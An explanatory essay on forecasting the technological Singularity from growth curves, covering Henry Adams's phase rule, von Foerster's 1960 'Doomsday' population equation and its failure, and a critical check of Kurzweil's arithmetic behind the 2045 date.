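# Forecasting the Singularity from historical transitions and models of accelerating change

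## The idea of the Singularity and the growth curves behind it

The Singularity is a hypothesised period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life beyond anything people can predict. Most people who expect it think machines more intelligent than humans will cause it. One way to forecast its date is to extrapolate from the past. Forecasters collect events (the origin of life, farming, industry, the computer) or quantities (world population, economic output), fit a curve to them, and extend the curve to the point where it becomes vertical or close to it. So far this method has produced dates from 1921 to the middle of this century and beyond.

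How much to trust a predicted date for the Singularity depends on the data, the choice of curve, and what the forecaster means by "Singularity". The word has had several meanings since the 1950s.

### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving in an orderly way, as 1/x does at zero. The earliest known use of the word for human history is second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam devoted one sentence to the conversation and gave no date for it and no curve. In mathematics, a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, near an "essential" singularity,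 but nothing in the memoir shows whether either man meant the term so strictly.

In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann himself wrote that the accelerating industrial revolution had reached an absolute limit in the first half of the twentieth century. He meant a limit on the geographical and political room technology had to spread into, and he said explicitly that he did not mean a limit on technical progress.

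The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the Singularity. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called this feedback an intelligence explosion. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

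In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to Good's mechanism. Vinge, a science-fiction writer in the mathematics department of San Diego State University, wrote the essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected the technical means to create it within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he was more specific, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

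Vinge based that window largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the few decades before 1993, and he drew no curve through human history. He also said that if the Singularity were not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work.

### Three meanings of the term

*An overview of models of technological singularity*, by the philosopher Anders Sandberg, lists nine senses of the word "Singularity" and finds three major groups among them. In the first group, it means accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and changes the economy and society as it does. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who dates the Singularity to 2045, uses the word this way. In the second, it means Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines improve themselves until they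 far exceed human intelligence. In the third, it means a time beyond which events cannot be predicted from present knowledge, a sense to which Vinge's essay also contributes.

Writers often treat the three as one, although each could occur without the others. Technology could accelerate for centuries without producing a self-improving machine. Superhuman machines could also arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg gives the case of machine ability that rises by the same amount every year from a very low start. Observers would notice little until it entered the narrow human range, which it would soon pass. He also notes that experts are usually weak at long-term forecasting even without a Singularity.

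Sandberg points out that using records of past change presupposes a long process already under way, and that such records probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion or a limit to prediction. Population figures and lists of great transitions are therefore evidence only about accelerating change. A forecaster who uses them to predict the arrival of superintelligence needs a separate argument.

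Sandberg also lists infinite progress in a finite time as a meaning of the Singularity, though he found few people, if any, who thought it plausible. Several forecasts still use equations with a finite-time singularity, meaning a date at which the equation gives an infinite value. This does not show that progress in the world will become infinite.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

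Three equations cover most of the forecasts. Each gives the growth rate dx/dt of a quantity x, such as population or output, in terms of its present size and a constant k that scales the rate.

In exponential growth, dx/dt = kx. The quantity x grows by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time is constant. Money at compound interest is a familiar example.

In hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = kx², so the percentage growth rate, kx, rises as x rises. Such a feedback could arise if a larger population produced more inventions and those inventions supported a larger population. Under this equation, 1/x falls by the same amount, k, every year, so it reaches zero at a finite date, t*, when x becomes infinite. Before that date, x = C/(t* − t), where C = 1/k.

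Logistic growth follows dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K), where K is a ceiling. While x is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Growth slows after the inflection point at x = K/2, and x then approaches K without reaching it.

If all three curves start at x = 1 with k = 0.02 per year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10, then the exponential is e^(0.02t), the hyperbola is 50/(50 − t), and the logistic curve is 10/(1 + 9e^(−0.02t)).

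| Years from start | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 1.98 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.0 | 2.28 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.32 |
| 100 | 7.39 | none | 4.51 |
| 200 | 54.6 | none | 8.58 |

All three curves start by growing at close to 2 per cent a year, and the terms that distinguish them matter only once x has moved well away from its starting value. After ten years the largest value exceeds the smallest by less than 5 per cent. Estimates of ancient population or output have errors larger than that, so a forecaster cannot tell from a short stretch of such data which curve it follows.

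Only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, because its doubling times keep halving. It doubles first in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in 6.25, and the sum 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … is 50, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. The exponential takes 34.7 years for every doubling, so infinitely many would take forever. The logistic curve slows down. Its first three doublings take about 41, 49 and 90 years, and it never completes a fourth because its ceiling is below 16.

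Sandberg discusses the more general form dx/dt = gx^φ, which has a finite-time singularity whenever the exponent φ is greater than 1. The date is so sensitive to φ that a modest error in the exponent can move a forecast by centuries. With the starting values above, x becomes infinite after 50 years if φ = 2 and after 500 years if φ = 1.1.

Some economists reject such equations outright, arguing that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too strict, because a simplified model need not hold for all time. One that ends in an infinity may still fit the data well until factors outside it take over. He compares this to the theory of gravity, in which infinities mark the point where the theory stops applying. This defence seems right, but if unmodelled factors intervene before t*, then t* no longer dates any particular event, and the forecaster can claim only that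 the present pattern must break by then.

Forecasters usually argue from graphs, and the shape of a curve depends on the axes. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor, exponential growth is a straight line. A hyperbola bends upwards more and more steeply, and a logistic curve starts out straight and then levels off.

A log-log graph has logarithmic scales on both axes. If the horizontal axis measures the time remaining until t*, the hyperbola becomes a straight line, because x rises tenfold each time the remaining time falls to a tenth. An exponential curve on these axes flattens out as t* approaches. However, t* must be chosen before the graph is drawn. Plotting events by "years before the present" sets t* at the present, even if unintentionally.

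### Henry Adams and the first dated forecasts

The American historian Henry Adams put dates on accelerating history half a century before Ulam's memoir. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) count him among the forerunners whom most accounts of Singularity thinking overlook. He made two attempts, and the second contains the whole method in a few lines of arithmetic.

The first is *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his memoir *The Education of Henry Adams* dated 1904. Adams measured progress by coal and estimated that the power the world drew from it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of the gain came from better engines, since those of 1900 drew three to four times more power from each ton of coal than those of 1840 had. Six doublings make a factor of 64, so his figures imply that coal tonnage rose only 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years.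 As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for each decade back to 1835, which gave 234 horsepower. He judged this accurate enough but named no ship from 1835 for comparison.

He had no figures for the time before 1800, so he proposed to assume a doubling period of fifty years for the eighteenth century, or perhaps twenty-five, because the period "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He was therefore assuming the acceleration before he had numbers to support it. He also expected that if progress kept up its nineteenth-century pace, all Americans alive in 2000 would have "unlimited power" at their command. This prediction failed, and it does not follow from his doubling rule, which describes exponential growth and multiplies power by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, over a century.

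Adams made his second attempt in the essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which he dated 1 January 1909 and which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, and treated human thought as a substance that changes phase in the same way. He considered only one change beyond dispute, the break between religious and scientific thought in the age of Galileo, so he placed the end of a Religious Phase and the start of a Mechanical Phase in 1600.

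Adams then needed a law of acceleration. He first tried the path of the comet of 1843, which fell towards the sun, swung round it and flew off again. But the comet gained speed far too slowly to match his estimate that the force available to society had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900. Its path would also have implied that humanity had already passed the equivalent of the comet's closest approach to the sun and was moving away. Adams turned instead to what he called the electric law of squares, under which the average motion of each phase is the square of the one before. He applied the rule in reverse to the length of the phases, so that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's.

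If the Mechanical Phase ran from 1600 to 1900, it lasted 300 years, and the Religious Phase before it lasted 300², or 90,000. The Electric Phase that follows lasts √300, or about 17 years, and ends in 1917. The Ethereal Phase then lasts √17.5, or about 4 years, and would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". Adams allowed that a physicist might want to extend the Mechanical Phase by another hundred years. It would then last 400 years and end in 2000, the Electric Phase would last √400, or 20 years, and the Ethereal Phase √20, or about 4.5 years, so thought would reach its limit in about 2025.

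The later date thus comes from moving one boundary by a century, which shifts the result by almost exactly as much. Adams suggested that the Mechanical Phase might have ended around 1870, when the dynamo came into use. His rule would then have put the limit of thought at about 1890, nearly twenty years before he wrote.

The square root is a deeper problem because its result depends on the unit of time. Taking the square root of 300 years gives an Electric Phase of about 17 years, but the same period counted as 3,600 months gives 60 months, or 5 years, and counted as 3 centuries it gives 173 years. A law of nature cannot depend on the choice of unit. The rule also has no finite-time singularity. If one keeps taking square roots after the Ethereal Phase, the next phases last about 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and their lengths approach one year, so their total grows without limit. Adams got his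 limit by stopping at the fourth phase.

*Henry Adams* (Young, 2001) gives Adams's dates as 1838 to 1918, so he lived to see 1917 but not 1921. Both 1921 and 2025 have passed, and no one has identified a limit that thought has reached. It is hard to say what would have confirmed his forecast, since he expected either an indefinitely long stationary period or a control of cosmic forces with consequences as surprising as the change of water into vapour.

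The date 2025 has attracted some attention since AI became a public concern. Fisher and Severini report that Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before that year, but this combines two separate passages. Adams used the phrase to describe the twentieth century as a whole, and 2025 comes from the variant with the longer Mechanical Phase. He also did not always expect the laws of physics to lead to progress. *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History* (Burich, 1987) describes the theory that Adams published in 1910, the year after he finished the "Rule of Phase". He applied to human society the law that usable energy constantly dissipates, and concluded that modern civilisation was already in decay.

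## The 1960 population equation that set a date of 13 November 2026

Adams based his forecast on one agreed break in history and a rule from physics. Half a century later, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted an equation to two thousand years of world population estimates and found that it gave an infinite population in late 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist, and all three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. *Science* published their paper, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", on 4 November 1960.

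### The mechanism and the fit

Biologists often describe a population in a limited space with a logistic curve. Crowded animals compete for food and attract predators, so growth per head falls as numbers rise. Von Foerster and his co-authors accepted this for fruit flies in milk bottles but doubted that it held for people. Creatures that communicate can cooperate, and if their links were strong enough, the whole population could be treated in game theory as a single player against nature. A larger population might then form a more effective coalition, protect itself better and grow faster.

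To put this into mathematics they started from the growth rate, a, which is births minus deaths per person per year. Exponential growth keeps a constant. They let it rise with the population, N:

a = a₀N^(1/k), and therefore dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants that the data must supply. If k is 1, the growth rate is proportional to N and the result is plain hyperbolic growth. The solution is

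N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year, t₀ is the year in which N becomes infinite, and K sets the scale.

The authors searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They dropped any that seemed to repeat another source and left 1958 out of the calculation. They then used least squares, which finds the constants that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

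| Constant | Fitted value | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| t₀ | 2026.87 | ± 5.50 years |
| K | 179 billion | ± 14 billion |
| k | 0.990 | ± 0.009 |

The estimates typically lay about 7 per cent from the curve. To use the equation for the middle of 1960, take the 66.37 years then remaining, raise them to the power 0.99 to get 63.6, and divide 179 billion by that. The answer is 2.8 billion people. The growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, or 1.5 per cent in 1960, and each doubling takes about half the time that is left. (The paper prints the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, but its own formula gives 0.503.)

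Von Foerster and colleagues thought their extrapolation was safe. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation and the population evidence of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond the last observation. That percentage understates how far they were extrapolating, because it compares the 69 years to come with the 1,958 already past. Under the equation, the population takes all those centuries to reach 2.7 billion and then goes to infinity in the next 69 years, which would cover an infinite distance on a log-log graph of population against time remaining.

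Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot also ran the equation backwards, for fun, and found that the population would have been one person about 200 billion years ago, far longer ago than any accepted age of the universe. They said the assumption about communication loses its meaning in the distant past. The only way they considered that it might stop holding in the near future was that society could decide to limit births.

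### The joke in the title

The day of the month was chosen for show. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, who called it a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The calculated value of 2026.87, rounded to two decimal places, covers 12 to 16 November, and the stated error of five and a half years widens the range to May 2021 through May 2032.

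Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. According to Canal 26 (2026), he acknowledged in *Time* soon after the paper came out that people would not literally fill the universe. The subtitle makes the infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years. The paper's most famous line, about great-great-grandchildren who will not starve but "will be squeezed to death", is a joke about the pessimists of the time, who expected famine.

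The data, the fit and the idea about cooperation were serious, and so was the final recommendation. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" recommended that society build a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. Keeping the population constant mattered more than the level at which it was held. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

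Few headlines included the forecast's condition. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) was published within weeks of the forecast. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) reports that a chemical-industry witness used the forecast before a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 to argue for pesticides, and that it appeared in a United States Supreme Court abortion case in 1971.

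### Thirty good years

The table compares the equation with United Nations estimates of the world population, both for the middle of the year and in billions.

| Year | Equation | Recorded | Error of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −7% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | −11% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | −4% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | +14% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | +263% |

The equation underestimated world population for three decades. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that it was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population was below its predictions from around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts the population still above the prediction in 1994, but the predicted and actual populations differed by only about 1 per cent in those years.

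The equation fits the recorded population well up to 1990, but its mechanism had failed earlier. Von Foerster proposed that the growth rate rises as the population rises. Between 1960 and 1975 the recorded population grew by 2.0 per cent a year, against 1.7 per cent in the equation. Between 1975 and 1990 the recorded rate fell to 1.8 per cent while the equation's rose to 2.3 per cent, and in the 1990s the rates were 1.5 and 3.2 per cent. The totals still fit until 1990 because the recorded population had started above the curve and did not fall below it until the 1990s. The failure could have been detected more than a decade earlier from growth rates than from totals.

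The formula overestimates the 2025 population even allowing for its margin of error. NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026) compares the formula's 131 billion people for that year with a United Nations figure of about 8.2 billion. Moving t₀ to 2032, the late end of its margin, and keeping the other constants still gives about 27 billion.

### What the demographers objected to

Demographers project a population by estimating fertility and mortality at each age, and they disliked a formula that replaced these estimates with three constants. Letters to *Science* followed in 1961. The Week quotes the sharpest verdict, from Harold Dorn, who expected in 1962 that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time, but its population totals held up for thirty years.

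A better objection was that a human population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. In the equation, the doubling time falls below nine months in the spring of 2025. The equation exceeds the limit set by births much earlier, in 1998. If there are 35 births a year for every thousand people, roughly the world's rate in the early 1960s, the population cannot grow faster than 3.5 per cent a year even if nobody dies.

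Ansley Coale, a demographer at Princeton, wrote to *Science* in June 1961 about the link between population density and growth, on which the equation depended. Evidence at the time went against this link. If communication and cooperation raise growth, countries with dense cities, telephones and near-universal schooling should have had the fastest-growing populations. Europe had all of these, but its population was growing more slowly than those of Africa and Asia.

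Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot defended themselves in print three times. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists their last reply, of April 1962, under the title "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". In demography, a projection gives the consequences of stated assumptions, while a forecast claims that the assumptions will hold. The subtitle of the 1960 paper makes it a projection. But the paper also forecast "with considerable confidence" that technology, which it said had kept pace with population for over a hundred generations, would do so for at least three more. That forecast was reasonable about food, but the equation failed because birth rates fell, which the three had expected to happen only through deliberate control.

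### Why the growth rate turned

Demographers call this change the demographic transition. In a society with high mortality, women have many children but many of the children die, so the population grows slowly. Medicine, sanitation and better food then cut the death rate. The birth rate stays high for a generation or more, so the population grows fast. Later the birth rate falls too, and growth slows again.

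Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that the population grew so much because more children survived, not because people decided to have more of them. Once parents could expect their children to live, they needed fewer births to raise the family they wanted. In towns, children cost more to house and school and do less useful work than on a farm. Women with more education tend to marry later and have fewer children, and contraception made smaller families easier to achieve.

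This broke the feedback in two ways. A death rate can fall only so far, so growth from falling mortality must end unless the birth rate rises. The technology and organisation that lowered mortality also helped lower the birth rate. In von Foerster's equation, success against nature always produces more people, but after the early 1960s it increasingly produced longer lives and smaller families.

The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is about the cut proposed in the 1960 paper. It fell without a peoplo-stat. Some governments, above all China's, limited births by force, but much of the decline came from families' own decisions. The population, about 8.3 billion in late 2026, is still growing because death rates have also fallen and the large generations born earlier are still having children. In the United Nations projection that Origo cites, it peaks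 at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then declines.

When the date arrived, newspapers mostly treated the prediction as a curiosity that had failed. Origo and UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) both wrongly called the predicted growth exponential, since exponential growth never becomes infinite at a finite date. UA.News also reports Cohen's remark that the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s. The 1960 paper therefore appeared within a few years of the end of the pattern it described.

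### Other fits, other dates

Later authors have fitted the same kind of curve and found different dates. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, fits a plain hyperbola to data for the past two thousand years, and his curve reaches infinity in about 2044. That is nearly eighteen years after von Foerster's date, a gap more than three times von Foerster's stated error. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well if k is 1.17.

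The date when the population left the curve also depends on which curve is chosen. Nielsen says growth began to slow around 1950, but his own constants give 3.1 billion people for 1970, when there were 3.7 billion. His curve does not rise above the actual population until about 2012.

Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, support the original date, but for a shorter period. They examined the growth rate directly, using 206 smoothed population figures covering twelve thousand years. If the equation holds, one divided by the growth rate should fall in a straight line and reach zero at the singular date. They find such a line, reaching zero in 2026, for about 290 years of the industrial era, but a different pattern in the last six decades.

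Their longer series gives less support to the claim about two thousand years. It shows a population that stayed near 200 million for more than five centuries in antiquity, while von Foerster's equation gives about 95 million for the year 1 and 126 million for the year 500. He reported a 7 per cent deviation between the curve and the estimates available in 1960, and later estimates have changed by considerably more than that.

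### A change of regime, or growth that moved elsewhere

Drozd-Rzoska and her co-authors compare the singular date to a critical point in physics, where a material changes state and its properties follow a power law as the change approaches. In their view, the equation correctly described population growth as it approached the date, but limits within the system diverted that growth before it got there. They take this as an encouraging precedent for the growth of AI, although only the analogy connects AI to population growth.

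Population growth did undergo a change of regime, but the 2026 date was of little use in predicting it. The change came some sixty years earlier, and nothing in the equation indicated when it would come. Like any finite-time singularity, t₀ set only a latest date for the pattern to break. It was already obvious that the pattern would break, because the length of a pregnancy limits how fast a population can grow.

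Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, argues that the hyperbola did not end but moved from population to technology. He starts from a model by Andrey Korotayev, who has also fitted a hyperbola to evolutionary milestones, and his colleagues. In the model, the level of technology, T, determines how many people the Earth can support, and the number of people affects how fast technology improves, a link for which the economist Michael Kremer has given an economic explanation:

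dN/dt = g(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

Here g, b and c are constants. The population grows towards the limit bT and stays close to it, so N is roughly proportional to T. Under the second equation, T then grows at a rate proportional to T², which is hyperbolic growth. Heylighen reports that the model explains over 99 per cent of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962.

He argues that after 1962 the feedback took a different form. When life becomes safer, parents do better by investing more in fewer children. Healthier and better-educated people each contribute more inventions, so "human potential" can keep growing even when the population does not, and technology should continue its hyperbolic growth. He suggests measuring this with indices of productivity. He puts the singularity at around 2040, give or take a decade or two, but says he places little weight on the number.

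This result does not follow from his equations. If the population levels off, N becomes constant and the growth of technology is proportional to T alone, which gives exponential growth with no finite-time singularity. To keep the hyperbola, he must also assume that each person's inventiveness rises in proportion to technology. Education and health have improved, but he offers no measurement showing that inventiveness follows this exact relation. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same slowdown. He argues that slower population growth meant a slower increase in researchers, which "cancelled" the singularity, though AI might revive it by turning money into researchers.

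Someone in the 1960s could have set up a test between these accounts by choosing one measure of productivity and a date when it would become infinite, then watching its growth rate. The rate should have kept rising if hyperbolic growth had moved to technology, and stayed level or fallen if the feedback had broken. With a date of 2040, for example, a plain hyperbola grows by 1.25 per cent a year in 1960, 2.5 per cent in 2000, 5 per cent in 2020 and about 7 per cent in 2026. World output per person, a rough measure of productivity, has grown by something like 2 per cent a year in recent decades, with no such rise. Nielsen's hyperbola for total world output also fails, since his constants make output infinite in about 1979.

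Heylighen could answer that output statistics leave out much of what technology does. He points instead to the speed of sending information, which he estimates rose from 0.03 bits per second for a letter carried on horseback to billions of bits per second for optical fibre, an increase faster than exponential. But his horseback figure assumes that the courier carried only one letter. If the courier had carried a hundred, the rate would have been a hundred times higher and the growth since then a hundred times smaller.

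## Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns and the year 2045

If hyperbolic growth did move from population to technology, as Heylighen argues, a forecaster needs a measure of technology with a long record. The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, and used it to forecast human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He set out the argument in a 2001 essay, expanded it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and kept both dates in the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

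### A cascade of S-curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil describes evolution as a process in which each stage makes the tools for the next, so progress keeps speeding up. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, and his clearest example is computing. He wrote for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but computers now work out many details of their successors. He also describes a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

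Kurzweil argues that each technology grows along an S-curve, leveling off as it nears its physical limits. A new technology then takes over and starts its own S-curve, and together these curves produce continued exponential growth. Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes one such S-curve. In 2001 Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide.

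He then plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by their price-performance, meaning the calculations per second that $1,000 buys after adjusting for inflation. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Price-performance kept growing through every change of technology, and the growth sped up. By his figures, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

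Kurzweil addresses the objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as rabbits in a new habitat run out of food. He accepts this for each technology but not for the series of technologies, because human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new methods. He thinks the limits of matter and energy will not constrain growth this century. The record supports him so far, but it covers only four transitions between five technologies. The law also does not guarantee that a successor will be ready in time. In 2001 the successor he expected, three-dimensional circuits perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, was still in the laboratory.

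### What his equations imply

Kurzweil puts the argument into algebra in an appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). V is the power of computers per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

This is ordinary exponential growth. To get the acceleration he saw in his data, he adds N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumes that N grows exponentially too:

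N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV, so dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The percentage growth rate of W now itself grows exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. W grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes this kind of growth as important and neglected. Kurzweil also considers other assumptions, some of which do lead to infinity.

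| Assumption about knowledge | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It grows in proportion to itself | dW/dt = cW | Exponential |
| Spending also grows exponentially | dW/dt = ce^(c₄t)W | Double exponential |
| It benefits from a network effect | dW/dt = W + W ln W | Double exponential |
| It grows as a power of itself above 1 | dW/dt = W^a, a > 1 | Finite-time singularity |
| Each addition multiplies its growth rate | dW/dt = C^W, C > 1 | Finite-time singularity |

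A small change to the model can change which of these results it produces. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) solves the power equation for exponents between 1 and 2 and says he was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity.

Kurzweil rejects the singular equations because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite, and because he thinks a double exponential fits the data. However, the mechanism he describes suggests a singular equation. Under his law, spending rises because computers improve, so spending (N) should depend on knowledge (W), but in his equation N depends only on time. If N rose with any positive power of W, the exponent of W in dW/dt would exceed 1 and the model would have a finite-time singularity.

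His choice also means that the equations contain no date for the Singularity. Kurzweil says that growth rates will remain finite but become so steep that they look vertical, after passing a "knee" where the curve turns upwards. An exponential curve has no such point. The place where it appears to turn upwards depends on the graph's scale, and extending the vertical axis to higher values moves it to a later year. To get a date, he has to choose a level of computing power and find when the curve reaches it.

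### The "Countdown to Singularity" plot

Kurzweil's best-known graph, "Countdown to Singularity", appears to imply a date for the Singularity. It is near the start of the 2005 book, in the pages that begin with *The Power of Ideas* (2005). Each point represents an event in biological or technological history. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie near a straight line.

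His caption gives the intervals from the origin of life to complex cells and from the personal computer to the World Wide Web. The other figures in this table are round conventional dates.

| Event | Years before 2005 | Next event | Years until next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | Complex cells | 2 billion |
| Agriculture | 10,000 | Writing, the wheel | 5,000 |
| Printing | 550 | Industrial revolution | 300 |
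| Computer | 60 | Personal computer | 30 |
| Personal computer | 28 | World Wide Web | 14 |

In every row, the wait for the next event is about half the time left before 2005. This is the hyperbolic pattern, with t* set at the year of the graph. If the pattern had continued after the Web appeared around 1991, the next event would have come in 1998, another in 2001 or 2002, and infinitely many more before the end of 2005. If the graph were redrawn in 2026 and the line were again straight, t* would be 2026. Kurzweil took no date from the plot, and he could not have taken 2045 from it, because its axis covers only years before the present.

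To show that the line did not depend on his own selection of events, Kurzweil also plotted fifteen lists of key events together. Three came from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and a University of Arizona project. One came from a scientific symposium, and one was the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". Eight more came from Paul Boyer, Barrow and Silk, Jean Heidmann, Phillip Tobias, David Nelson, Göran Burenhult, Johanson and Edgar, and Richard Coren, and the last two came from the physicist Theodore Modis. The lists disagree about dates, so the combined points form a thicker band, but the slope is the same. Combining lists removes one person's quirks but not habits that all the compilers share, such as recording recent events in more detail. Modis later interpreted the same milestones as growth that levels off.

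### From computing prices to 2045

Kurzweil derives the 2045 date from trends in the price-performance of computing. In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil (2005) says that the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, and that this will be "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, reconstructed his derivation from the 2005 book.

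Kurzweil first estimated the computing power of one brain. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶, his estimate of what it would take to reproduce the functions of every brain region. He multiplied this by ten billion brains to get 10²⁶ for all of humanity, then compared that total with the computing power that people would buy in a year.

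| Quantity | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computation | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Purchases of $1,000 each | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| New calculations per second each year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Calculations per second of all human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Ratio of new machines to all brains | 1 | 1 billion |

The table uses the low end of his range for the early 2030s. By then, each year's new computers already match all human brains. Kurzweil does not call this the Singularity because he does not consider the expansion of intelligence profound enough. He reserves the term for a ratio of a billion. AI Impacts finds it unclear why a ratio of a billion would transform the world but a ratio of one would not. It also notes that he compares one year's production of machines with the whole stock of brains, although this makes little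 difference if machines last only a few years.

The choice of ratio largely fixes the date. Kurzweil's appendix contains a formula that he fitted to the twentieth-century machines, where S is the number of calculations per second for $1,000:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives 0.00001 for 1900, 2.5 billion for 2000 and 10¹⁶, the equivalent of one brain, for 2023. If spending stays at a trillion dollars a year, it gives different ratios in the following years.

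| New machines each year compared with all human brains | Year |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 2034 |
| A million times | 2042 |
| A billion times | 2049 |

By Kurzweil's own formula, the billionfold ratio arrives in 2049, not 2045. For 2045, the formula gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ calculations per second for $1,000, roughly a fortieth of what the book's argument requires. Between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, the book's figures imply a doubling about every five months, while the formula gives one about every nine months.

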